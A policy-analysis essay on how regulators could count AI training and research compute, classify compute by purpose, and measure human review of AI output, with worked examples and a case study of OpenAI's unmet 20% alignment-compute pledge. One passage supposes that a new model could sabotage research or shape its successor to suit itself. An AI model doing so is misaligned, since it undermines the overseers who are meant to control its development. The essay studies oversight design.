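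In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a problem are synthetic data, so the Commission's rule on discarded samples appears to include all of them. The Commission expressly excludes the training of reward models, which score the attempts, but does not mention the compute used to run them. The developer in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on another family of language models, included this compute. During each stage of reinforcement learning, 32 Nvidia B200 chips ran a language model that scored the results, and the developer counted them as a separate block of hardware. Counting this compute is the more cautious reading, and an auditor can easily check the amount because the chips did nothing else in that period.

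### Models built from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is often larger. The European Commission leaves the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total, but Casper and colleagues count it, as does Aguirre. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating its outputs took 10²⁴ and training the student took 2 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 3 × 10²⁴ under the Commission's rule and 5.3 × 10²⁵ if the teacher's training counts, nearly 18 times as much.

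Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show what a narrow boundary can omit. Its developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the model from which V3 gained some of its abilities through distillation. Casper and colleagues give no figure for R1, so the example does not show how much including it would raise the total.

If a developer makes several students from one teacher, each student's total will include the teacher's compute in full. This is acceptable for a limit on individual models, but a regulator that added the totals together would count the teacher several times. A developer that buys outputs from another company's teacher will not know how much compute that teacher used. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. They also recommend a separate threshold for spending,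 since an auditor can read the cost of the outputs from an invoice.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds up the compute used to train all the merged parameters, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that the merged model's capabilities do not grow in proportion to its compute total, and that some companies routinely merge parallel branches of one training run. If the branches share the same pre-training, a fair total would count it once, but the Commission's guidelines do not state this explicitly. The Forum counts all the compute when a developer combines models and then trains them further together. It treats models as separate if they only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter.

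The rule sets differ most when a developer builds on an openly available model. If the developer starts from another company's open model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to build and adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission counts the cumulative total, 1.1 × 10²⁵. Casper and colleagues would count only the 3 × 10²⁴, because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model or dataset, and because its capabilities are a baseline that anyone can obtain with no effort.

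Both reasons are sound for a reporting threshold, but the second creates a problem for a cap. Every time someone released a stronger open model, all developers could start from it with their full allowance, so the most capable legal model would improve even though the cap had stayed the same. Casper and colleagues recognise a related problem and mention SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, which had a secondary threshold for further work on models already above the main one. They also note that a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute used to make it. They suggest that regulators should still count the compute behind anything the same developer released within, for example, six months before the new project began.

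### Work that only reduces risks

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out of the total any work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national-security risks. If this work used up part of an allowance or pushed a model over a threshold, developers would have a reason to do less of it.

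The European Commission only partly accepts this reasoning. It excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly, because these do not improve the model's capabilities. It does count training a model to refuse requests, because this changes the model's parameters.

A broad exemption for safety work is risky because much of that work also has commercial value. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data may also improve the data's general quality. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies can present ordinary development as safety work, and they would require a rigorous written justification that an auditor can examine. That may be enough for a threshold, but a cap would give companies a stronger reason to claim the exemption wrongly.

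### The one-third rule for modified models

The Commission's one-third rule indicates when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for the modification is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Orrick notes that the rule applies only to other companies, and that further work by the original provider counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses.

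The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. Under a fixed limit, a small change to a large model could count as a new model while a thorough change to a small one did not. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above one third as exceptional. A company above that limit has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

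Developers often keep their compute figures secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

The substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. Suppose again that an original without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its changes without becoming a provider, but one that doesn't know it can use only 3.3 × 10²², which is 60 times less. The substitute keeps modifiers from being exempt just because the original's compute is secret. However, the secrecy burdens the modifier and not the original developer, which could end it by publishing one number.

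The one-third rule also has no provision for adding up changes by different companies. If three unconnected companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, the final model would have taken 1.9 times the original compute to produce, but none of the three would have crossed the limit.

### One model under the three rule sets

Suppose a developer builds a language model in the order shown below. All amounts are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

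| Activity, in order | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2.0 | Not addressed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning for capability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse criminal requests | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
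| **Total** | **12.7** | **8.2, or 10.2 with synthetic data** | **10.2** | **12.4** |

Under the seven principles, the model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP during pre-training. The failed runs and synthetic data already amount to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total reaches 10²⁵ when pre-training has used 5.5 × 10²⁴ of its 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the Commission's rules, the total is 9.0 after pre-training and 9.9 after the first round of fine-tuning. Training the model to refuse criminal requests then takes it over the threshold of 10. The developer could stay below the threshold by skipping most of this safety training, and Casper and colleagues want to remove that incentive. Under the Forum's brief, the model crosses the threshold at the same point if the synthetic data are included, and never crosses it if they are left out.

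In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission before its total crossed the threshold of 10. The Commission expects a provider to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts, and a planned total of 10.2 would already require notification. An estimate of 9.0 would be within the permitted 30% margin and below the threshold. The developer would then have to monitor its compute use and notify the Commission once it knew the total would exceed 10.

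Small changes to the project would change the totals again. If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 8.2, while Casper and colleagues would still count 12.4 because the developer did the work itself. If another company had trained and openly released the pre-trained model, Casper and colleagues' total would fall to 5.4, assuming the failed runs still belonged to the new project.

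The Commission would then apply the one-third rule, and the result would depend on which of its two definitions it used. Fine-tuning alone amounts to 17% of the original's compute, but fine-tuning and synthetic data together amount to 46%. The narrower count applies if the model has no systemic risk, but the cumulative total, including the base model, is 10.2, which creates a presumption of systemic risk. The guidelines do not explain how to resolve this circularity.

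A regulator can handle such disagreements more easily if it receives a separate compute figure for each activity. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with the developer's method and its reasons for each estimate and exemption. The report should also give amounts for the activities the developer left out. The regulator could then recalculate the total if it rejected an exemption or changed its rules. The EU notification requires only the total, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it.

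Itemised reports need some allowance for small items, but the allowance must also be small. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. In the example, the synthetic data account for just under 20% of the Commission's total, so leaving them out would reduce it from 10.2 to 8.2.

Casper and colleagues also want regulators to revise thresholds and counting rules perhaps every three or six months. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold but had not committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Frequent revisions would be harder to manage under a cap, because a change in the counting rules could make a training run illegal after it had begun.

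### Splitting a project among affiliates

A developer might try to lower its totals by dividing a project among companies that it owns or works with. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an affiliate then adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. This is just under a third of the original compute, so the affiliate would not become a provider if the Commission treated it as independent. The first company would report 9 × 10²⁴, and nobody would report the combined 1.19 × 10²⁵.

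The European Commission can prevent this by treating the affiliate's work as the provider's own. Any development "on behalf of the provider" counts as part of the same model, and control over the model's weights may be important in deciding who made a change. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also published answers on how responsibility can shift with operational control of the resulting system. When a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission decides these questions case by case, which gives it flexibility but makes the outcome harder to predict.

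Casper and colleagues would put the aggregation rule into the definition of a developer, which could include several legal entities in a formal partnership. This is meant to stop partners from using the exemption for open models. Without it, one company could use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a half-finished model and publish it, and a partner could download it and use another 8 × 10²⁴ to finish it. Each would report 8 × 10²⁴, although the finished model took 1.6 × 10²⁵. If the two companies count as one developer, the partner has to include the first company's compute, as long as the release was recent.

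The definition depends on a contractual agreement, so companies that cooperate informally could escape it. Companies could also wait out the six-month period, although a delay that long would hurt a frontier developer. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced projects, and projects in which many participants each train part of a model, to more detailed standards.

If a cap applied to each company's compute rather than to each model, the regulator would have to add together the compute of all companies under common ownership or control, even when they work on separate models. Otherwise, if the cap were 10²⁵ FLOP a year, a developer with two subsidiaries could claim three allowances. Joint projects between independent companies would need another rule. If two companies each used their full allowance on half of a joint model, they could train it with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the whole project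 against each company's allowance would prevent this, as would a separate cap on each model.

These rules work only if the regulator knows which companies are cooperating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the legal regimes it examined all rely on developers to report their own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to detect whether a developer has avoided a threshold by splitting its training across reporting boundaries.

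## Can research, safety and customer compute be told apart?

A limit on research compute depends on how compute is classified as well as how much is used, because the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic was running Claude on a million Amazon chips, most of them serving customers. In the evening, Anthropic used some of the chips for training runs, which it paused during the day when customer demand rose. An auditor who knew the number of chips and their running hours would still need job records to divide those hours between training and serving customers.

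### Why some proposals cap research compute

Most compute rules concern the training of one model. The final run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small share of a company's research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and unreleased models.

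A cap on single runs would leave most of this work unlimited. A regulator that measured only final runs could also miss growth in research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The claim that final runs take about a tenth of research compute goes back to one estimate for one company. Epoch AI started from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure, which gave a total of $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs behind the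 models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million.

Several of these steps could be wrong:

- If OpenAI did not spread the research cost at all, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12.5%. If it spread the cost over three years, the share would be about 8%.
- For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The lowest values together give $130 million and the highest nearly $1.2 billion, so this model alone could account for anything from 3% to 24% of the total, though neither extreme is likely.
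- The documents included a projection for the last quarter of 2024.
- The shares measure money, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If final runs achieved 35% utilisation and all other research 20%, a share of 9.6% of the spending would be about 16% of the operations.

The Chinese figures support the general pattern, but both companies are small. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year Denain and Wu examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million, not counting the hardware it owns. "About a tenth" is a reasonable estimate of the share OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. For other companies and years, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that final runs are a minority of the spending.

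### A yearly cap with a tax below it

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes combining three restrictions. The main one is a hard cap on each company's annual research compute. Below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional unit of research compute more expensive, but it applies only above a threshold high enough to spare small companies. A separate cap on the size of any single training run is a backstop.

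Calero prefers caps for dangers that could appear suddenly once models become capable enough, such as a loss of control, and a tax for harms that grow more gradually, such as social disruption. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. He would adjust the limits as evidence came in, and let a company earn a higher cap by showing convincingly that it could manage faster progress safely.

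He gives no rates, so suppose, for example, that the cap is ten units of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and each unit costs $140 million. The first four units are tax-free, the next three are taxed at 25% and the last three at 100%. A company that used nine units would pay about $1.26 billion for the compute and $385 million in tax. If it passed off its last unit as customer use, it would save $140 million in tax. A tax therefore gives companies a reason to mislabel research well before they reach the cap.

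The backstop is necessary because a yearly cap does not control how a company divides its allowance. A company that normally uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs could cancel its experiments and train one model with up to ten times as much compute as usual. The backstop also helps against mislabelling, because one huge training run would be harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

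Calero would measure research compute by adding up the FLOP of all activities, including failed runs. He argues that spending and accelerator-hours are easier to game and would affect companies unevenly. As a rough check, an auditor could subtract the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. He acknowledges that this fails if the company labels research as customer use, because the false label lowers both the declared research figure and the result of the subtraction by the same amount.

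Calero also names two weaknesses that better records would not fix. A cap on each company restrains only the leaders, so their followers could catch up. The leaders would also keep benefiting from research that others publish, which might justify an additional cap on the whole field.

### Floors for customers and published safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the AI employees' statement of July 2026, has the same goal but would set minimums for other uses of compute. Each frontier company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve external customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside non-profit organisations. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

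A customer floor of 100% would amount to a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any compute its customers did not need. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap that the government could impose quickly. Companies might prepare for it by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, but they would have no compute for training new models.

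Floors have an advantage over a direct cap when a job has no clear label. Under a research cap, the auditor has to show that a disputed job was research, whereas under floors the developer has to show that it served a customer or produced published safety work. Otherwise the job counts toward the 5%. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof, because it knows far more about its own jobs than the auditor does.

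The small remainder is also the main weakness of the design. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and must use at least 70 for customers and 25 for safety, which leaves five for capability research. If it labels three more units of capability research as customer use, its records still show 70, 25 and 5, but the real division is 67, 25 and 8. The company does 60% more capability research than the rule allows by overstating its customer compute by only about 4%.

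A tighter limit requires a more accurate audit. If research were allowed 50 units, the same three hidden units would increase research compute by only 6%. To keep hidden research below a tenth of the five-unit allowance, an auditor would have to confirm the customer figure to within about 0.7%, whereas the EU accepts a 30% margin for training compute. A direct cap at 5% would be just as sensitive to false labels.

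The AI Futures Project expects some leakage even from honest companies. In its model of the policy's effects, it assumes that the published safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them, which doubles the effective research share to 10%. The three mislabelled units would raise it to 13%.

Limits set as percentages also don't fix the absolute amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Five per cent of the later fleet is about 87,000 chips, not much less than the whole fleet two years earlier. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than Aguirre's proposed limit for a training run. If a regulator checked the percentages only once a year, the company could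 use its whole fleet for research for 18 days and serve customers or do safety work for the rest of the year. A single-run cap like Calero's would close part of this gap, as would checking the shares every week.

### Jobs that fit more than one label

A developer could use synthetic data to have research compute counted as customer compute. It could sell access to its model to another company, which would use the model to generate training examples, select the best and sell them back. The generation would look like ordinary customer use, and the other company would have paid for it. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside.

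Calero would let developers buy data from contractors but count the compute used to produce it against their caps. In his view, compute belongs to research if the results benefit research in some way and the company either controls the compute or pays for it through another company's service. An auditor could estimate the amount of compute from the price of the data, as with outputs bought from another company's teacher model.

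Compute that produces customer logs is harder to classify. When a person asks a chatbot to correct a program, the company runs the computation to serve that person, but it can later train a new model on the conversation. Under a literal reading of Calero's principle, the original computation could then count as research, because the company controls it and its results benefit research. If a company trains on one conversation in a hundred, it is unclear whether 1% of its customer compute should count or all of it. The label might also change a year after the computation, if the company decides then to reuse old logs.

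The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by forbidding companies to train on customer data or any other data they retain from serving customers. The auditor would then check what goes into training instead of dividing each conversation between two purposes. However, companies would lose examples of real mistakes that could help them improve their products. Unless the rule made an exception, it would also block some safety uses, such as training a filter on real attempts at misuse.

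AI agents that work inside the company are also hard to classify. An agent that designs an experiment is clearly doing research. Calero mentions agents that work on the company's finances as an edge case. Under his principle, they would not count unless their work benefited research. Under the floors, their compute would come out of the same remaining 5% as research, because they neither serve external customers nor produce published safety work. This is crude, but the auditor would not have to judge what each agent was doing. Many agents would fall between the experiment designer and the finance agent, such as one that repairs software used by both the research department and paying customers.

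Disputes like these could eventually affect most of a developer's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company which automates its research will devote 20% of its compute to generating synthetic data, 35% to experiments for its automated researchers and 5–10% to running them. If the forecast is roughly right, training runs, which are the easiest research jobs to recognise, will take only about a fifth of the company's compute.

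Some work serves both safety and capability, so its purpose can remain unclear even when an auditor has complete records. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Researchers use this method to make models follow human intentions, but it also makes the models more useful and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to serve both purposes. It doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because companies know much more about the work than a regulator would and many cases are ambiguous.

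### Publication in place of a safety test

The AI Futures Project proposes asking whether a company has published the work, not whether it is "really" safety research. A company that used compute set aside for published research to improve its models would pay the full cost, while its competitors could use the results for free, so it would have little reason to put commercially valuable research there. Auditors would have a much easier question to answer, and outside researchers could notice obvious abuse.

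By default, companies would publish all the code and the results of every job in the safety allocation. Exceptions would need approval in advance, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and would have to ensure that any progress on capabilities became public. The required allocation would start at about 5% of compute, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it, perhaps to 25%, once the arrangement seemed to produce useful safety work.

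Requiring publication could make safety research less useful. A company would hesitate to use its best models and production code in experiments if it had to reveal them afterwards. Its researchers might study older or simpler systems instead, and their results might not apply to the models that matter most. Allowing more secrecy would make the research more relevant, but someone would again have to judge its purpose. The AI Futures Project says it does not know the best balance between secrecy and openness.

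Publication discourages capability research, but any that still happens benefits everyone, including foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project considers publishing all US AI research less desirable if the United States does it alone than under an international agreement, which is one reason it limits the domestic requirement to safety work. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable method for getting past a model's safeguards. The auditors would have to approve exceptions for it, and those decisions would again depend on judgement.

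The incentive is weaker if competitors cannot use the published results equally well. A company with ten times as many chips as its rivals could publish a training method that works only at very large scale and still be the only one to profit from it. Even a smaller company would benefit from delaying publication, since six months' exclusive use is valuable in a field that changes this quickly. The rule would therefore need a short publication deadline, counted from the end of each job.

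Publication also doesn't ensure that the research is good. A company could use its 25% on large, repetitive experiments from which nobody learns anything. Outsiders could see this, but the company would still have met the floor.

The AI Futures Project considers internal audits a competitive alternative to publication. Auditors would check inside the company that the compute went to safety research, and would estimate how much the company's main models would gain from any insights into capabilities. The government would then adjust the floor to account for these gains. The research could stay secret and use the newest models, but the auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which publication is supposed to make unnecessary, and also quantify the benefit to capabilities.

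### Limiting research to older models

As an alternative to the floors, the AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles the waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's principles but is at least three times as long. The rule would not limit the amount of research compute, so a company could devote its entire fleet to research as long as the AI systems helping its staff were old enough.

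According to the project's own modelling, progress under this rule would be faster than under the floors at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels. That is an advantage if the greatest danger comes late, when AI systems do most of the research. The rule would also delay when a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. And because companies could sell a model before using it for their own research, the public would have time to learn about it first.

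An auditor would not have to measure shares of compute, so the problem of the small remainder disappears. But the auditor would have to decide several other things:

- **When a model finished training.** Suppose a company trains a model in January and fine-tunes it in September. If only the first date counts, a company could keep improving an "old" model indefinitely, even by training it on the answers of a newer one. If every update restarts the nine months, even a minor correction would put the model out of use for research.
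- **Whether an activity is AI research.** The AI Futures Project says that auditors would need to look at what a model does and decide whether it is conducting or assisting with such research. Writing a training program clearly qualifies. Translating a researcher's email or repairing a general software library is less clear.
- **Whether the newer model contributed indirectly.** A new model that generates training data or scores another model's answers may affect the successor more than one that helps an engineer to write code.
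- **Whether an exemption applies.** Companies need to run a new model in order to test it, and they may want to use it for safety research or for monitoring other systems.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify these activities with some practice. It would prefer exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Another option is to combine the age rule with a minimum amount of compute for published safety research, and to ban safety research on all other compute. New models could then help only with safety work that the company publishes, and auditors would not have to check claims that a secret project was safety research.

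The necessary records should exist, since a company can log which model handled each request and which employee or program sent it. A single request from the training team to a three-month-old model could be enough to show a violation, whereas showing a violation of the 70% floor requires adding up all the compute. However, one request may be trivial, so the regulator would have to decide how many violations justify a penalty. Outside auditors can check these logs only as far as their access allows. Rival states would need a technical way to classify workloads without trusting each other's labels.

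### How developers divide their compute now

Published figures show roughly how much compute goes to customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated each use's share of Anthropic's compute from the company's IPO prospectus, published in October 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used reported spending.

| Developer and period | Customers | Research, training and internal use |
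|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% for paying customers and 5% for free users | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for paying customers and 7% for free users | At least 66% |

The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. OpenAI's 2024 figure, for example, probably leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. None of the figures separates safety research from capability research, so a regulator cannot use them as a baseline for a safety floor.

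Anthropic's figures do show how drastic the suggested floors would be. The company used at most 34% of its compute for paying and free users in the first half of 2026, so it would have to more than double that share to reach 70%. Its compute cost $8.95 billion in those six months, and 5% of that is about $450 million. Training, research and internal use, including any safety research, cost at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic says its customers consistently want more compute than it can supply, so it could probably find users for some of the compute it took from research, but it is uncertain whether demand would fill the whole 70%.

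Free use is also a weak point in the customer category, because auditors can check paid use against bills and payments, but free users don't pay. Free access took up to 7% of Anthropic's compute, more than the 5% that the floors would leave for capability research. If an auditor could not confirm that those users were real, the company could more than double its capability research by reporting the extra research compute as free use. A regulator could count only paid use towards the customer floor, but companies would then have a reason to end free access.

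Revenue is a poor substitute for measuring customer compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A year later, it earned $6.84. An auditor who applied the earlier ratio to the later sales would have overstated customer compute sixfold.

For its internal records, Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and serving customers. Its published accounts show that it was far below a 70% floor, but with the method undisclosed, accounts like these would not show whether a company reporting 70% had really reached only 67%.

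### OpenAI's pledge of 20% for alignment

OpenAI once promised something close to an allocation floor. In July 2023, its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It described the team as its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, and said this effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

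OpenAI closed the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to 20%. The sources said that the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budgets, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

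According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. If that percentage is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power would be smaller, because older chips are less powerful. For example, in a fleet of 2% A100s and 98% H100s, the A100s would provide only about 0.6% of the peak computing power.

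These reports are strong evidence that the team got less compute than the public had been led to expect. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the promise as worded. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, the reported 1–2% would have been on schedule when OpenAI closed the team. The sources also described what one team received, whereas the promise covered work by many teams, and nobody has published a figure for the others.

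The base of the percentage was also unclear. "Secured to date" refers to a fixed amount in July 2023, so the promised compute would not have grown with the company. If that amount equaled OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, a fifth of it would have been about 20,600 H100-equivalents. That is 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 and just over 1% of its estimate for the end of 2025. The promised amount would have been larger if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

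OpenAI could have used information it already had to make the promise checkable, by stating the amount in H100-equivalent hours for each quarter, listing the teams whose work would count, and letting an outside auditor compare the total with its quarterly budgets and job logs. A legal floor would need the same details and a penalty for falling short.

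## Which units of human oversight can be counted?

A regulator could count human oversight in reviewer-hours, minutes per decision, decisions per reviewer per shift, the share of AI outputs that people review, AI agents per supervisor, or the number of qualified staff. Payroll or ordinary business software holds records for each of these units. But most of those records show only that somebody was at work or pressed a button, while a limit on oversight load requires evidence that somebody reviewed something.

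Oversight also differs from compute in that a developer wants its compute to look small under a cap, but its human effort to look large under an oversight load limit. An upper bound on compute, such as a cloud invoice, can therefore prove that the developer complied. Payroll gives an upper bound on review time, which can prove a violation but not compliance. If a company needs 5,000 reviewer-hours a day and its payroll shows only 3,200 hours of work, it has broken the rule. If the payroll shows 5,000 hours, the company may still have broken the rule, because staff may have spent half of that time in meetings.

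### Six units and their records

The table applies the first four of the five tests for an auditable measure, since the fifth depends mainly on the penalty.

| Unit | Are the unit and boundary clear? | Usual records | Independent cross-check | What the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer-hours | Yes, if the rule defines review and excludes breaks | Shift logs, timesheets, payroll | Tax and bank records confirm paid hours | Other work done in the same hours |
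| Minutes per decision | Yes, if the rule fixes a start and an end | Approval timestamps, screen activity | Logs held by an outside software supplier | Reading away from the screen, idle screens |
| Decisions per reviewer per shift | Partly, because staff can merge or split decisions | Approval logs | Number of changes in the finished software | Size and difficulty of each decision |
| Share of outputs reviewed | Only with a complete count of outputs | Approval logs set against release logs | A separate copy of the code and its history | Depth of review |
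| AI agents per supervisor | No, because one agent can start others | Agent platform logs, team assignments | Compute records, in part | How much each agent does |
| Qualified staff | Yes, if the rule names a qualification | Payroll, certificates | Tax authorities, certifying bodies | What the staff do all day |

Outside evidence is strongest for staff numbers and paid hours. Employees want their full wages and tax authorities keep their own copies of the figures, so a company can't easily invent 600 reviewers, though it can give existing engineers that title.

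Approval timestamps measure review more directly. If a reviewer approves one change to a program at 10:00 and the next at 10:02, she spent at most two minutes on the second, unless she had read it earlier. At 200 approvals an hour, she has an average of 18 seconds for each. Screen activity logs also show when she opened each change and whether she scrolled to the end, but not whether she read it.

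A limit of 50 code changes per eight-hour shift allows an average of 9.6 minutes for each decision, but a reviewer could still rush 49 approvals and spend the remaining time on one. A minimum time per decision would prevent that, but reviewers would then have to wait for the minimum to pass even on trivial corrections. Both limits also depend on what counts as one change. A developer that combined every ten small changes into one would cut its count by 90% without reducing the amount of code to check. An auditor with access to the code could notice that the average change had grown.

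The share of outputs reviewed is difficult to use as a measure because a company can change the total. A company that reviews 9,000 of its 10,000 outputs has a share of 90%. If it moves the 1,000 unreviewed outputs to a system the rule doesn't cover, its share rises to 100% without its staff reviewing any more outputs.

AI agents per supervisor is the hardest unit to define because it is unclear which agents to count. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that "interactive" agent hours outnumbered employee hours by six to one in the same month. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would accumulate about 5 million hours a week, which at six to one would imply 21,000 employees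 working 40 hours each. More likely, "interactive" hours leave out many agents that run without a person in the conversation. Lawmakers who set a limit of, say, ten agents per supervisor would have to decide whether those agents count, and whether an agent that starts 20 helpers is one agent or 21.

### Reviewer-hours for 30,000 changes a day

Suppose a developer's AI systems write 30,000 code changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing every change would take 5,000 reviewer-hours a day, or 625 people working eight hours each.

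The general formula is

R = N × s × m ÷ (60 × h)

R is the number of reviewers, N the number of changes per day, s the share that people review, m the minutes per review and h the hours each reviewer spends reviewing per day. Eight hours is optimistic for h, since people take breaks and attend meetings. If h is six, the company needs 834 reviewers. If the AI systems also work seven days a week and the reviewers work five, it needs 1,167.

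The formula can also be turned round to give the number of changes that a workforce permits:

N = 60 × R × h ÷ (s × m)

If 625 reviewers work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on every change, the limit is 30,000 changes a day. It doubles to 60,000 if they review only half the changes, and doubles again to 120,000 if they also spend only five minutes on each review. A load limit therefore restrains AI activity only if the law fixes both the share of changes reviewed and the time spent on each review. Otherwise the developer can raise its own limit by reviewing less.

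Some companies may already be unable to do full review. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If the output doubled and reading speed stayed the same, reading would fill the whole week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the constraint on the company's software development. A load limit based on full review would make that constraint a legal one, so the company could no longer relieve it by reading less.

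Reviewing only a sample of the changes takes proportionally less work. The next table assumes that 30 of the 30,000 changes contain a serious fault, that the auditor or company picks changes at random, and that a reviewer recognises every fault in the changes she sees.

| Share reviewed | Reviewer-hours per day | People at eight hours | Chance of finding at least one fault | Faults found on average |
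|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 625 | 100% | 30 |
| 10% | 500 | 63 | About 96% | 3 |
| 1% | 50 | 7 | About 26% | 0.3 |

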